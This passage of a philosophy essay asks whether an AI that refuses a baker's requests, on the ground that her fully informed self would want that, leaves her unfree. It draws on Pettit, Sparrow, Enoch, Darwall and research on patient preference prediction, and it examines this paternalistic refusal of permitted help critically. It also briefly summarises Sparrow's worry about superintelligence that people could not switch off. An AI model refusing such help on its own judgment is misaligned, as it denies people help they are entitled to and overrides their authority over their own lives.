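The AI tracks Ines's idealized wish, since its refusal would end if that wish changed. A defender of the AI might say that Ines therefore controls it, but being tracked does not give a person control. An anaesthetist who adjusts a drug to a sleeping patient's heartbeat tracks his condition very closely, and the patient controls nothing. On Pettit's definition in the 2026 draft, a system controls for an effect when it can reliably bring the effect about in varied circumstances, guided by its picture of those circumstances. By this definition, the AI controls whether Ines has the plan. Ines does not, because she does not know what her idealized wish is and cannot change it by deciding to. Her hypothetical consent, which she would give under stated conditions but has not given, does not direct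 anybody either.

In variant 3 the AI hands over the plan if Ines insists, so the result in the row about her stated wish changes. But the variant does not specify whether the AI has to give way or chooses to. If it gives way only because it thinks this is polite, it might stop, and insisting would work only for as long as the AI wanted it to. Ines needs control that the AI cannot take back, which seems to be why Arnold and Harris's formulation requires both control and constraint.

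### Flattery and adapted wants

Pettit argues in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011) that even a very reliable disposition to leave people alone does not make them free. His argument builds on a point that Berlin made against Thomas Hobbes, who thought that a person is free if nothing hinders him from doing what he wants to do. Berlin saw that a prisoner could then free himself by coming to want to stay in his cell. This is absurd, so a free person must also be able to do the things he does not want to do. In Berlin's image, all the doors must be open, including the ones he has no intention of using.

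Pettit applies the same reasoning to Berlin. If a person is free whenever nobody closes any of the doors, then a slave can free himself by charming his master into leaving them all open. This also seems absurd, because the slave may be more comfortable but he still has a master. So freedom requires that the doors be open and that no doorkeeper be able to close them.

The point about adapting one's wants also applies to the AI. Suppose that six weeks after the refusal Ines finds that she enjoys going through her accounts and is glad that the AI said no. Her wants now match the AI's decision, but she could not change that decision and could not change a new one either. The AI was right, but that gives her no control over it. She may have good grounds for being glad, whereas the prisoner may be deceiving himself, but neither has gained any say over the decisions that constrain them.

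Adaptation also raises a problem about idealized wishes. People who grew up with an AI that often refused to help might come to value struggling alone far more than they otherwise would have, and might still do so with full information. The AI's refusals would then match their idealized wishes partly because of its earlier refusals. A defender can answer that full information includes knowing how one came by one's values, and that some people would give up values acquired this way. But others would endorse them, as people often endorse the values of a strict upbringing. The row about idealized wishes misses this problem because it covers only whether the AI follows those wishes, not where they came from.

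Flattery is a harder case because it doesn't work on this AI, which wants nothing from Ines and won't treat her better for being nice to it. So the absurd result Pettit describes, in which someone grovels his way to freedom, can't arise between them. Carter and Kramer explain what the flattering slave lacks without appealing to domination. The slave can speak frankly, and he can spend the afternoon as he likes, but he can't do both, because he would lose the master's indulgence if he spoke frankly. He is less free because that combination of actions is closed to him. Ines gets the same answer however rude she is to the AI, so on their view the need to please it closes no such combination to her.

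A republican can answer that the slave's flattery was never essential to the argument. If the master's favour does not free a slave who has worked for it, it should not free one who gets it without trying. This seems right to me, but it assumes that being subject to someone else's will is bad whatever one has to do to live with it, which is close to what the republican was trying to prove. The argument from flattery is therefore weaker against the AI than against a human master.

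Ines can't flatter the AI, because it treats what she says only as evidence about her. For the same reason, she can't change its answer by objecting. A human master who can be charmed can also feel shame, and might give in to a slave who protested often enough. Ines avoids the indignity of courting the AI's favour only because it takes no instructions from her.

### Sparrow's argument against friendly masters

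In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, told *Life* magazine that once computers had control, people would survive at their sufferance and, with luck, might become their pets. Sparrow starts from this remark. Much of the writing on superintelligence concerns the Friendly AI problem, which is how to ensure that a superintelligent AI keeps caring about people. He argues that solving this problem would still leave people unfree, just as a pet with the run of the house is unfree because its owner can end that arrangement at any time.

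Sparrow rejects the objection that a friendly AI's power would not be arbitrary, since it would interfere only in people's interests. He replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that even power that serves people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it. Power must be "hostage to reason", he says, which requires two things of a government. It must listen to reason and justify what it does in terms its citizens accept, and citizens who remain unconvinced must be able to check it and, in the last resort, overthrow it.

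He considers an AI that would ask people what they want and then carry it out, acting as an executive and not a legislature. He accepts that AI can often be useful in this way. But the literature he criticises assumes that a superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to limit it. If so, being consulted is another benefit that people enjoy only for as long as the AI chooses.

The AI in variant 1 goes some way towards listening to reason, because it tells Ines why it refuses, but the refusal stands whether or not she accepts the explanation. Sparrow also worries about AI that could defeat an attempt to regulate it or switch it off, though nothing suggests that this AI could. Ines lacks something more modest, a way to reverse the refusal within the four months before her savings run out. A parliament's ability to shut the AI down one day would not give her that.

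Sparrow then considers an AI that is certain never to act against people's wishes because it will never want to. He admits that this case strains republican intuitions and our understanding of free will and possibility, but he thinks people would still be unfree because the AI could "eat" them if it wanted to. Freedom would require that the AI be unable to act against their interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it ever to want to. This is roughly the difference between the goodwilled AI and the fixed AI, and Sparrow in effect concedes that a fixed AI might leave people free.

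He has three doubts about whether the concession matters. A thing that cannot have certain desires may not be an agent, and so may not be truly intelligent. It may be impossible to impose such limits on a superintelligence. And an AI's fixed idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own. The last two doubts concern real systems, and the bakery case sets them aside by assumption.

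The doubt about agency matters more here, because only an agent can dominate anyone. Luck points out that most people are incapable of forming a genuine desire to torture an innocent child for fun, and they are agents all the same. Sparrow might have in mind a much larger set of impossible desires. But God, as many philosophers conceive of him, cannot have any immoral or irrational desire, and few of them have concluded that he is not an agent. Pettit asks only that an agent pursue its goals reliably in varied circumstances, guided by how it represents them, and the fixed AI does that. It still has to work out what each person would want, and it acts on its own conclusion. (Luck himself accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, and questions whether that would be so bad.)

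I think the concession goes too far. It follows fairly naturally from the tracking account, the one Sparrow quotes, because an AI that cannot act against people's interests is forced to track them. But the fixed AI refuses Ines however much she insists. If refusing her is compatible with her freedom, that can't be because she has any control over it.

Sparrow's last argument uses the eyeball test. He argues that people could not relate to a superintelligence as equals because they would not be its equals. They would have a strong incentive to pander to it, as cats and dogs work to please the people who feed them, and they might live in fear that their luck would run out. They would also find it harder to make plans if they always had to worry about how it would react.

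The argument involves two separate inequalities, one in intelligence and one in power. Ines can look a chess grandmaster in the eye although he is far cleverer at chess, and she could do so even if he were cleverer at everything. On Pettit's version of the test, which is whether she has good reason for fear or deference, superior intelligence matters only if it brings a power to interfere with her.

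On that version, the AI does better than the superintelligence in Sparrow's argument. Ines has no reason to pander to it, since pandering gets her nothing, or to fear its malice or moods. But she does have reason to fear its refusals. In variant 6, she may lie awake knowing that the AI could end her pain and that nothing she says tomorrow will make it do so. Her fully informed self would presumably not share this fear, but the actual Ines is the one who has to relate to the AI. So she passes the part of the test about deference and, at least in the pain case, probably fails the part about fear.

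What Ines knows also matters, because she has only the AI's word that its prediction is right, and a sensible person in her position would be wary of it. Pettit treats this as separate from whether she is free, because he thinks people can have adequate security without being aware of it. But the security he means comes from law and social norms, and critics of republicanism press hardest on whether good character could also provide it.

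Sparrow concludes that a concern for freedom gives people strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence, though he allows that there may be circumstances in which they should agree to become an AI's pets. He suspects that writers on friendly AI overlook the problem of domination partly because they think of freedom as non-interference, and partly because rich and powerful institutions fund their work. His suspicion may be fair, but it does not show that this view of freedom is wrong.

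### The gentle giant

Kramer gives the best example in support of that view. He imagines a man so large, strong and clever that he could easily become the tyrant of his community, but who is gentle, has no wish to rule, and goes off to live alone in the hills. By the republican definition, the man seems to dominate everyone in the community, because he could interfere with any of them whenever he chose and they could not stop him. Kramer thinks it implausible that this makes them less free.

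The view behind the example, which Moen attributes to Hillel Steiner, Carter and Kramer, is that a person is free to do something as long as nobody prevents her. How free she is depends partly on how likely others would be to stop her if she tried various things, so a power that its holder will almost certainly never use barely reduces her freedom. Carter and Kramer can still say that most slaves are very unfree, even those with kind masters, because human kindness is unreliable and slaves usually have to behave in certain ways to keep it.

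Tomas runs the hardware shop next to the bakery. He also asks the AI for a plan, and the AI gives him one because his fully informed self would want him to have it. Suppose the chance of the AI ever refusing him is one in a million, and a refusal would lower his prospects by 80 points, as it would for Ines. His expected loss is 0.00008 points. Suppose also that there is a one in 200 chance that a burglar will rob him this year, which would lower his prospects by 10 points. That expected loss is 0.05 points, 625 times as large. If we measure unfreedom by expected loss, Tomas should worry about burglars and hardly think about the AI.

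The giant seems harmless because he never interferes with anyone, but the AI refuses Ines. If the refusal is interference, its probability in her case is not close to zero, since it has already happened. The probability that the AI will interfere with her against her idealized wishes is close to zero, but Carter and Kramer cannot rely on it, because on their view a locked door makes a person unfree to go through it even if she would, on reflection, want it locked. They could return to the objection about withholding and deny that a refusal prevents her from doing anything. But if the refusal does prevent her from doing something, then on their view she is unfree to do it, even if the AI is right to refuse.

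So the gentle giant supports the AI's defender mainly on behalf of people like Tomas. For them the argument is strong, and its best form starts from Pettit's own view that social norms or the prospect of ostracism may be enough to restrain the rich. A norm leaves a rich man able to ruin his neighbour but makes him unlikely to do it, because it makes him not want to. If a dislike of ostracism is enough to protect the neighbour, an AI's goodwill, which by assumption is far more reliable, ought to be enough to protect Tomas.

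The draft also compares good laws to antibodies, which protect people just by being there, whether or not people know about them. A reliably benevolent character protects people in the same way.

I think the best republican reply is that a norm gives other people some control over the rich man. He behaves because of what his neighbours would do to him otherwise, and they can adjust that pressure in response to his conduct. Nobody in the town has such control over the AI's goodwill. This difference explains why people might prefer to depend on norms, but it does not show that probability is irrelevant. If the rich man would probably ignore the townspeople's disapproval, nobody would call his neighbour secure. Republicans seem to need both a check that other people control and some assurance that it will usually work.

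### What is possible for the AI

Kolodny objects that republicans, whom he calls "possibilists" according to the 2026 draft, worry about things that merely could happen. If a person is dominated whenever someone could encroach on her, however firmly he is set against doing so, then her complaint is only that he treats her badly in some imaginary world. Kolodny would rather attend to how people actually treat and regard one another. He also thinks the republican view makes domination inescapable, since any group of people could in principle join together against any individual, and no law could protect her if everyone else turned against her.

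Pettit replies by distinguishing two kinds of possibility. Interference is possible *for* an agent that has the means to interfere with a person, knows it, and can do so at will. It may also be possible *that* an agent with this power will come to exist, or that an existing agent will acquire the means. In the first case, the person is already under someone's power. In the second, she only might be at some point, and this should concern her only as far as it is likely. Pettit allows that probability matters in the first case too, because she will worry more if the agent is likely to turn hostile. But she can also object to being under its power, however unlikely that is.

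On Pettit's account, domination isn't everywhere, because people who could form a dominating group don't dominate anyone until they can act together. He gives the example of a café full of hostile racists. They dominate a customer who walks in if each of them knows that the others would back him up should he taunt the newcomer or order him out. If none of them knows this, they could still become a dominating group, but they aren't one yet. Pettit borrows another example from Lovett. Drivers can act together to avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but this doesn't enable them to attack cyclists together, because they have no shared plan for doing so.

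Pettit's reply is less decisive about goodwill. It shows that republicans who complain of the giant are complaining of something real, the giant's power, but not that such power is bad when its holder will almost certainly never misuse it. For that, Pettit relies on examples such as Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, in which law and culture give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. On Kolodny's account, subordination depends on how the two of them regard and use that power. If subordination were Nora's only problem, Torvald could solve it by being entirely goodwilled, perhaps even regretting his power. Pettit thinks she would still have a complaint. Many readers will agree, but some of their agreement may come from the marriage and not from the power alone. A marriage lasts for years and shapes everything Nora does, while the giant has no such place in anyone's life.

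The distinction separates the goodwilled AI from the fixed one well. The goodwilled AI can refuse Tomas today. It has the means and knows it, and only its own will prevents it, so on Pettit's view Tomas is under its power even though he has his plan and will never be refused. The fixed AI cannot refuse Tomas while his fully informed self would want him to have the plan. Someone might redesign it one day, or Tomas's idealized wish might change, but these are things that might happen, and they should worry him only in proportion to how likely they are.

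Ines gains less from the change of design. The fixed AI still refuses her, and insisting does not change its decision any more than it changes the goodwilled AI's. But it can refuse her only because her fully informed self would want it to. If that makes the refusal in some sense her own decision, no other agent's will stands in her way. If not, she is subject to a power she cannot direct, and it makes little difference to her that the AI could not have chosen otherwise.

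## Whether a correct prediction can replace a person's own decision

A defender of the AI can argue that its refusal does not impose another agent's will on Ines. On this view, she asks for the plan only because she lacks information, and she would choose the refusal herself if she had it.

1. If Ines were fully informed and reasoning well, she would want her actual self to work the problem out alone.
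2. What she would want in that condition is her own will, and her request for the plan is a mistake about it.
3. An agent that does what a person wills carries out her decision and does not impose one of its own.
4. So the AI, in refusing, carries out Ines's decision.

This defence is stronger than an appeal to goodwill, because a kind master still makes the decisions himself. A secretary who turns away callers on her manager's instructions, by contrast, has no power over the manager.

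People also act on wishes that others don't know they have. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, adapts an example from John Stuart Mill. A man is about to cross a bridge without knowing that it is unstable, and a bystander who shares no language with him holds him back. This seems permissible, and the natural explanation is that the man would agree if he knew about the bridge. But the bystander loses this excuse once an interpreter arrives who can explain the danger. The AI shares a language with Ines. It can't give her all the information, because that would include the plan, but it can tell her what she would conclude if she had it. In variant 1 it explains its reason and still refuses.

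### What an ideal adviser would want

The case grants the opening premise, which can mean two things. Ines's fully informed self might want her to work alone, or might want the AI to make her work alone whatever she says. Enoch mentions the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you his book if you asked, but would resent your borrowing it without asking. Similarly, Ines might want to struggle with her accounts and still want the last word on whether she does. If so, the AI should tell her its prediction and then give her the plan if she insists, as it does in variant 3. The defence works only if her fully informed self wants the AI to refuse her even when she insists.

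Even on that reading, the AI has predicted only advice. Railton's theory of a person's good describes an idealized self who advises the actual one. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him. This explains why Lonnie would do well to order water, but it does not permit a café owner who knows about his condition to take his money for milk and bring him water. She may refuse to sell him milk, but only because the milk is hers, not because he has agreed to go without.

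Advice gives a person a reason to act and leaves the decision to her, whereas permission changes what someone else may do. A doctor who correctly advises a patient to stop smoking does not gain the right to take away the patient's cigarettes. If being right were enough to give someone that right, anyone who knew better than we did what was good for us would be allowed to manage our lives.

A defender could reply that the doctor is another person, while the adviser in this case is Ines herself, fully informed. But the fully informed Ines doesn't exist. The actual Ines has asked for the plan, and the AI has only a true prediction about what she would want if she were fully informed. It's hard to see how the refusal could be her decision when she has not made it.

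### A hypothetical contract

John Rawls argued that just principles for a society are those its members would agree to if none of them knew their own place in it. Ronald Dworkin objected in 1975 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose someone would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, when he didn't know its value, and learns on Tuesday that it is worth much more. The fact that he would have agreed on Monday doesn't entitle anyone to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

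The owner on Monday was ignorant, however, while the idealized Ines is well informed. So suppose a dealer knows that damp in the owner's house will soon ruin the painting, and that the owner would sell at once if he knew this too. If the dealer takes the painting and leaves a fair price on the table, he may have done the owner a favour, but his knowledge does not make this a sale.

Enoch explains the objection by treating consent as a power. A person who consents makes it permissible for others to do things to her that would otherwise be impermissible, but the power has this effect only if she uses it. Consent she would have given under other conditions doesn't have this effect, just as water that would have been there under other conditions doesn't help someone who is thirsty.

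He also sets out an objection that could do more damage to the AI's defence, because it makes Ines's wish irrelevant even if it counts as hers. Her fully informed self would want to struggle for some reason, perhaps because she would learn to read her accounts and never need rescuing again. If the refusal is permissible because she would have this wish, and she would have the wish because of that reason, then the reason makes the refusal permissible and the wish isn't needed to justify it. If this is right, the AI is acting on its own judgment of what is good for Ines, even if it calls that judgment her will.

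Enoch accepts this argument except for its last step, the claim that the wish contributes nothing to the justification. A substance's physical structure determines whether it dissolves in water, but several structures can make a substance soluble, and a biologist may need to know only that it is soluble. In the same way, an unconscious patient might have consented to a transfusion out of fear of death, duty to her family or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If a doctor may treat her whatever her reason would have been, the consent she would have given explains why better than any one of those reasons does.

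The AI can use this reply. It would withhold the plan if Ines's fully informed self wanted to struggle, whether out of pride or curiosity, and hand it over if she did not. Enoch warns, though, that the reply is weaker when the hypothetical condition includes being rational, since asking what a rational person would agree to may amount to asking what reasons there are. Ines's idealized wishes are those she would have if she were "reasoning well", so the reply works best if that means reasoning soundly from her own aims. If it means wanting whatever there is most reason to want, the AI's decision again does not depend on her will.

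### Sovereignty and non-alienation

Enoch answers Dworkin by proposing that whether something hypothetical can replace something actual depends on why the actual thing mattered. Hypothetical water can't replace actual water because people want water to drink. Actual consent matters partly because of autonomy, and Enoch thinks "autonomy" covers two concerns.

Enoch compares two patients who will die without a blood transfusion. One is a Christian Scientist who refuses it because of her faith, and the other refuses because he is anxious about needles. Enoch is unsure whether doctors may treat either of them, but he is sure that treating the Christian Scientist would be more troubling. If both fall unconscious, treating the anxious patient seems acceptable, but treating the Christian Scientist remains a problem.

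Neither patient would have consented to treatment, so hypothetical consent can't explain the difference between them. What they would want if they were rational can't explain it either, because we can suppose that reason would cure the man of his anxiety and the woman of her faith. Enoch thinks the difference remains even if both would be glad of the treatment afterwards.

Enoch's explanation is that she endorses her refusal, while the frightened man does not endorse his. She wants to be someone who refuses, but he may well wish to be rid of his fear. Treating her against her faith would therefore be an attack on who she is. Enoch calls the concern to avoid such attacks "non-alienation", and he thinks hypothetical consent can serve it. If a doctor knows what someone would agree to in conditions that bring out the desires she identifies with, the doctor can tell whether a treatment fits the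 life she has tried to lead.

The other concern is sovereignty, or who has the last say. Enoch imagines that his daughter sometimes keeps the salt from him at dinner because she worries about his health. He tells her that he understands the risk and wants the salt anyway. If she still refuses, she violates his autonomy, although nothing central to his life is at stake. The decision is his, so it doesn't matter what he would have decided under other conditions. Hypothetical consent therefore can't serve sovereignty at all. Like Sparrow, Enoch thinks that a benign dictatorship is still a dictatorship, even if it governs in line with everybody's deep commitments.

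Sovereignty allows small corrections. If a composer seems to have written a wrong note, correcting it may respect her decision, unless she insists that the note is right. The AI could likewise correct a slip in Ines's request for the plan, such as a wrong figure for her rent, but the request itself is not a slip.

In variant 1, the AI may do well on non-alienation, but its accuracy does not guarantee this. Suppose Ines cares most about keeping the bakery open for the people who work there, but her fully informed self would let it close for the sake of what she would learn. The prediction would be correct, but the actual Ines might hardly recognise herself in it. Enoch's hypothetical conditions are meant to bring out commitments she already has, but full information could also give her new ones.

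It is less clear whether the AI's refusal offends against Ines's sovereignty. The salt example shows that one person can offend against another's sovereignty just by withholding something. But the salt is on the family table for everyone to use, whereas the AI devised the plan, so Ines is not obviously entitled to it. She has the last say on whether to accept help and on how to run her bakery. Whether she also has the last say on receiving this help probably depends, as interference did, on whether she could count on getting it.

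Her claim to sovereignty is much stronger in variant 6, which concerns treatment for her own pain. Enoch's closest case is a conscious Christian Scientist who, facing death, gives in to temptation and asks for a blood transfusion. Enoch finds it clear that the doctors should give it to him, but allows that this may be because the doctrine is wrong or the patient has very good reasons to live, rather than because of sovereignty. The parallel is imperfect, since pain relief may not save a life. But the doctors should grant this patient's request even though it conflicts with a faith he knows he holds. In variant 6, the AI refuses a conscious person's request because of a wish she does not know she has, which is a weaker reason to refuse.

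The defender could say that Ines's request is defective because fear and pain distort what people want. Enoch's later paper, *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, argues for a narrower view, on which a preference fails to be autonomous when an injustice played the right kind of part in causing it. Fear of losing a bakery is a reaction to bad luck, so on that account Ines's request would ordinarily count as autonomous.

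### Patients who cannot decide

Medicine already acts on predictions about what someone would want. When a patient loses the capacity to decide, a surrogate, usually a relative, decides for her. Under the substituted-judgment standard, the surrogate tries to choose as the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a factual question, what she would decide in these circumstances if she had capacity, and a moral claim, that the right choice is the one she would make. The alternative standard, best interests, is to choose whatever most promotes her well-being. Doctors need one or the other because, as *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes, most people leave no advance directive, and the directives that exist often don't cover the situation that arises.

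In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of how accurately surrogates predict patients' choices. Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined scenarios, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* reports that the studies covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired responses, and that more than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to save or sustain life. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than those assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made no significant difference, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* brings together studies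 that asked people to imagine brain disease, permanent confusion or a similar impairment. In those studies, agreement between patients and surrogates ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

High agreement rates can make surrogates look better at predicting than they are. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes 200 pairs of patients and surrogates who considered hypothetical strokes. In one scenario, surrogates correctly predicted whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted it, so a surrogate who always answered "yes" would have done slightly better. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Here chance would produce agreement about 95.1% of the time, so kappa is (96 − 95.1) ÷ (100 − 95.1), or about 0.18. Across the four scenarios,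 raw agreement was 76.5%, and kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18.

Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a statistical alternative in 2014. Researchers would ask many people about their characteristics and the treatments they would want, and a model would estimate what a particular patient would probably choose. Critics objected that a patient's treatment should depend on her own values, not on what people of her age and background tend to prefer. In reply, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed adapting a large language model to data about the individual patient (*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, 2024).

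*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports what its researchers call the first proof of concept for a machine-learning predictor of patients' preferences, using data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on ageing. The predictor's mean accuracy was 70.6%, which its developers describe as about as good as or better than typical estimates for human surrogates. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites a study outside medicine in which a language model given interviews with people predicted their attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy.

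Even an accurate predictor would be hard to recognise in practice. Earp and colleagues point out that doctors can't check a prediction with a patient who has lost capacity. If she dies, they never can, and if she recovers, her illness may have changed what she wants. The bakery case avoids this difficulty by assuming the prediction is correct. But the medical proposals still don't support the AI's refusal, because their supporters want prediction for patients who can no longer answer for themselves. According to *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, the key principle for an adult with capacity is that her own wishes guide the decision. A better predictor would give doctors a reason to consult it more often about unconscious patients, but no reason to stop asking conscious ones.

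The substituted-judgment standard also differs from the AI's. A surrogate asks what the patient would decide if she had capacity, whereas the AI asks what Ines would want if she had full information. Ines already has capacity and has decided to ask for the plan, so an AI applying the medical standard would give it to her.

Severe pain in variant 6 would not be enough to make Ines a patient whose wishes others must guess, as long as she could still understand the treatment and ask for it. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 in England and Wales, people are presumed to have capacity, and the test applies to a particular decision at a particular time, as Kong (2015) explains in *The Space Between Second-Personal Respect and Rational Care*. Even when someone fails the test, the Act encourages those deciding for her to involve her and consider her feelings and values. Kong argues that we also owe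 people with diminished capacities the respect that Stephen Darwall's theory ties to competence.

The same technology can also help people decide for themselves. Earp and colleagues welcome the suggestion that a predictor could draft an advance directive while a person still has capacity, so that she can edit and approve it. Her approval would turn the prediction into her own decision. The AI could similarly tell Ines what it predicts and ask whether she agrees.

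### What people give up to decide for themselves

Some people would rather decide for themselves even when someone else would decide as well or better. Economists have tried to measure this preference separately from the results of deciding. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) had subjects play a principal who could keep a decision about a project or delegate it to an agent. Each principal set the terms on which she would delegate, which showed when keeping and delegating the decision were equally attractive to her. The experimenters then turned the possible earnings under each arrangement into a lottery and measured how much money each lottery was worth to her.

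The lotteries involve no decisions, so a principal values them only for their earnings. Suppose she was indifferent between delegating and keeping control, but valued the lottery based on delegating at 12 and the one based on keeping control at 10. The difference of 2 is the value she put on the decision right itself. Bartling and colleagues found that most subjects put a positive value on it.

Someone who won't delegate a decision to another person might want power over that person, or independence from them, more than the decision itself. Research with AI agents helps separate these motives. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) had the same participants decide separately whether to delegate to an AI agent and to a human one. Participants were more willing to delegate to the AI, but they delegated too little to both, even when they knew that the agents performed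 better. The researchers suggest that reluctance to use algorithms may come less from distrust of AI than from a general preference for making one's own decisions.

This preference can't show that the AI wrongs Ines. People would pay extra for a window seat, but nobody wrongs them by sitting in it first. Someone who would happily let others decide everything for her could still have a complaint if they took over without asking. The findings also give no reason to doubt the AI's prediction, because if Ines values deciding for herself, her fully informed choice would already reflect that.

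The refusal leaves Ines every decision about the bakery except whether to have help. In a survey of 289 US adults, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who worried that automation would reduce their personal fulfilment wanted less automation, so it is quite believable that a fully informed Ines would want to do the work herself. But in their written answers, participants often wanted an AI to carry out much of a task while they kept oversight or the final say. They wanted to choose for themselves where the AI's part should end, and variant 1 denies Ines that choice.

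### Consent given in advance

In variant 4, Ines has made that choice by asking the AI beforehand to refuse her. This is a Ulysses contract, named after the hero who ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while the Sirens sang. Some psychiatric patients make similar arrangements, authorising treatment they expect to refuse when they next fall ill.

Dworkin's objection does not apply, because Ines actually agreed. She has exercised her sovereignty, and the AI's prediction hardly matters now. A much less capable AI, with no idea what a fully informed Ines would want, would have the same reason to refuse her.

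The difficulty comes when Ines asks for the plan after all. She may be doing what she foresaw, looking for a shortcut at the end of a bad week. Or she may have changed her mind, because the bank is calling in her loan or because she no longer cares about managing alone. The agreement is useless if any later request cancels it, as Ulysses' orders would have been if his crew had untied him when he asked. But if no request can cancel it, her decision in January binds her completely in April, when she has to live with the result. Real changes of mind are common enough to matter. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. Enoch's patient who asks for a transfusion against his faith does not settle the question, because he never told his doctors to ignore such a request.

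An accurate AI could tell whether Ines had really changed her mind, but if its judgment alone determined whether her instruction still stood, it would again be withholding help at will. She would do better to settle in advance how she can end the arrangement. Pettit's example of the locked-up drink offers a model. In the version in *On the People's Terms*, the drinker himself gives a friend the key and tells the friend to return it only at 24 hours' notice. The friend may refuse him tonight, but the drinker still controls whether he gets the key tomorrow. Ines could tell the AI to give her the plan if she still wants it a week after asking. With four months of savings she can afford the wait, and a passing impulse would probably not last that long.

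Waiting is much worse when the help is pain relief. Suppose a woman writes in her birth plan that she wants no pain relief, then asks for it in labour. A midwife might remind her of the plan, but few people would think she should hold the woman to it, even for a day. The woman did not know how the pain would feel when she wrote the plan, and any notice period long enough to test her resolve would make her endure the pain she now wants to stop. If Ines had given the same instruction about the treatment in variant 6, it would justify a reminder and perhaps a short pause, but not a refusal she could not reverse.

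## The authority to make demands about one's own life

When a woman in labour asks for pain relief, her midwife should give it because she asked, and not only because the request is evidence of pain. Stephen Darwall's moral theory in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) explains how a request can itself be a reason to act. The theory may also give Ines a complaint that does not depend on whether refusing to help her counts as interference.

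### Two ways to get someone off your foot

Suppose a man is standing on your foot. Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, compares two ways of giving him a reason to move. One is to show him that you are in pain. If he sympathises, he will see your pain as a bad state of affairs that he is well placed to end. Anyone else who could end it would have the same reason. You would not need to speak to him, since a whimper could show him your pain.

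Or you could demand that he get off. This gives him a reason that applies to him in particular, as the person standing on you, and that depends on your authority to make the demand. If he accepts that authority, he must also accept that you may complain if he stays where he is. Darwall calls such a reason second-personal, because it exists only where one person can address it to another as "you". The authority behind it, second-personal authority, is the standing to make a demand of someone who is then accountable to you for meeting it.

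The two kinds of reason can support different actions. In *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, Darwall (2006) imagines that you could override Anna's choice and thereby shock Ben out of overriding Carla's. If all that matters is how many people have their choices overridden, you have no reason to spare Anna, since it happens to one person either way. But Anna can demand that you not override her choice, and this gives you a reason not to, whatever Ben does to Carla. Darwall allows that other reasons might outweigh this one.

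Someone could also avoid stepping on people's feet without recognising anybody's authority. Darwall describes a man who treats the rule against stepping on feet as more important than anything else, but denies that he answers to anyone for keeping it. Although he won't step on anyone's feet, he does not respect the people around him as persons, because he does not think any of them could demand that he keep off their feet.

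### The sergeant's order

Darwall defines second-personal authority together with valid demands, second-personal reasons, and accountability, and none of the four can be present without the others. When a sergeant orders a private to do ten push-ups, her order is a valid demand because she has authority over him in such matters. The order gives him a second-personal reason to do the push-ups, and he is accountable to her if he does not. In an example from Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the sergeant belongs to the Red Army and the private to the White. She then has no authority over him, so her order is not a valid demand, it gives him no second-personal reason, and he is not accountable to her for disobeying it.

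The private may still have other reasons to do push-ups, such as his health, but Darwall holds that no fact of that kind can establish any of the four notions. Even if the exercise would be good for him, that does not show that anybody is entitled to order him to do it. Similarly, we ought not to contradict ourselves, but other people usually have no standing to demand that we reason well unless we are working something out together.

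Darwall also uses the sergeant to argue that everyone who can make and answer demands has an equal basic authority. The sergeant may warn the private that she will put him in detention if he disobeys, but a bully without any rank could make the same threat. To see her warning as different from the bully's, she must suppose that the private can recognise her right to give the order and can hold himself to it. If she blames him for disobeying, she must suppose that he could see for himself that he is to blame. So although she outranks him, she treats him as also having the authority to hold people, himself included, to valid demands. Darwall concludes that making any demand commits us to this equality.

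The theory needs this step if Ines is to have authority in relation to an AI that knows far more than she does, and critics find this step the hardest to accept.

### The broccoli

Darwall applies the theory to parents who want their daughter to eat her broccoli. While she is small, they may consider only her welfare and give her protests little or no independent weight. When she visits in middle age, her wishes should decide what she eats, and even urging her to eat the broccoli after she has protested is objectionable.

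On Darwall's account, paternalism is chiefly a failure of respect, and only secondarily a mistake about someone's good. He agrees that adults benefit from making their own choices. Suppose parents weigh this benefit against the value of a good diet and conclude that their adult daughter would still be better off if they talked her into eating her greens. Darwall thinks they would almost certainly be wrong, but that even if they were right, they would be failing to recognise her authority to demand, "within certain limits", that others let her make her own choices.

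The AI's accuracy is irrelevant for the same reason. Darwall compares demands with testimony. If a witness says that the traffic light was red, her word counts only as far as she is reliable, and a camera can show that she was wrong. The daughter's protest is a demand about what her parents do, and it rests on her standing to decide what she eats. A dietitian could refute testimony about nutrition, but evidence that broccoli would be good for the daughter does not remove that standing. Likewise, a correct prediction that Ines would want to struggle if she were fully informed may show that she is mistaken about what she would want, but it does not show that the decision is no longer hers.

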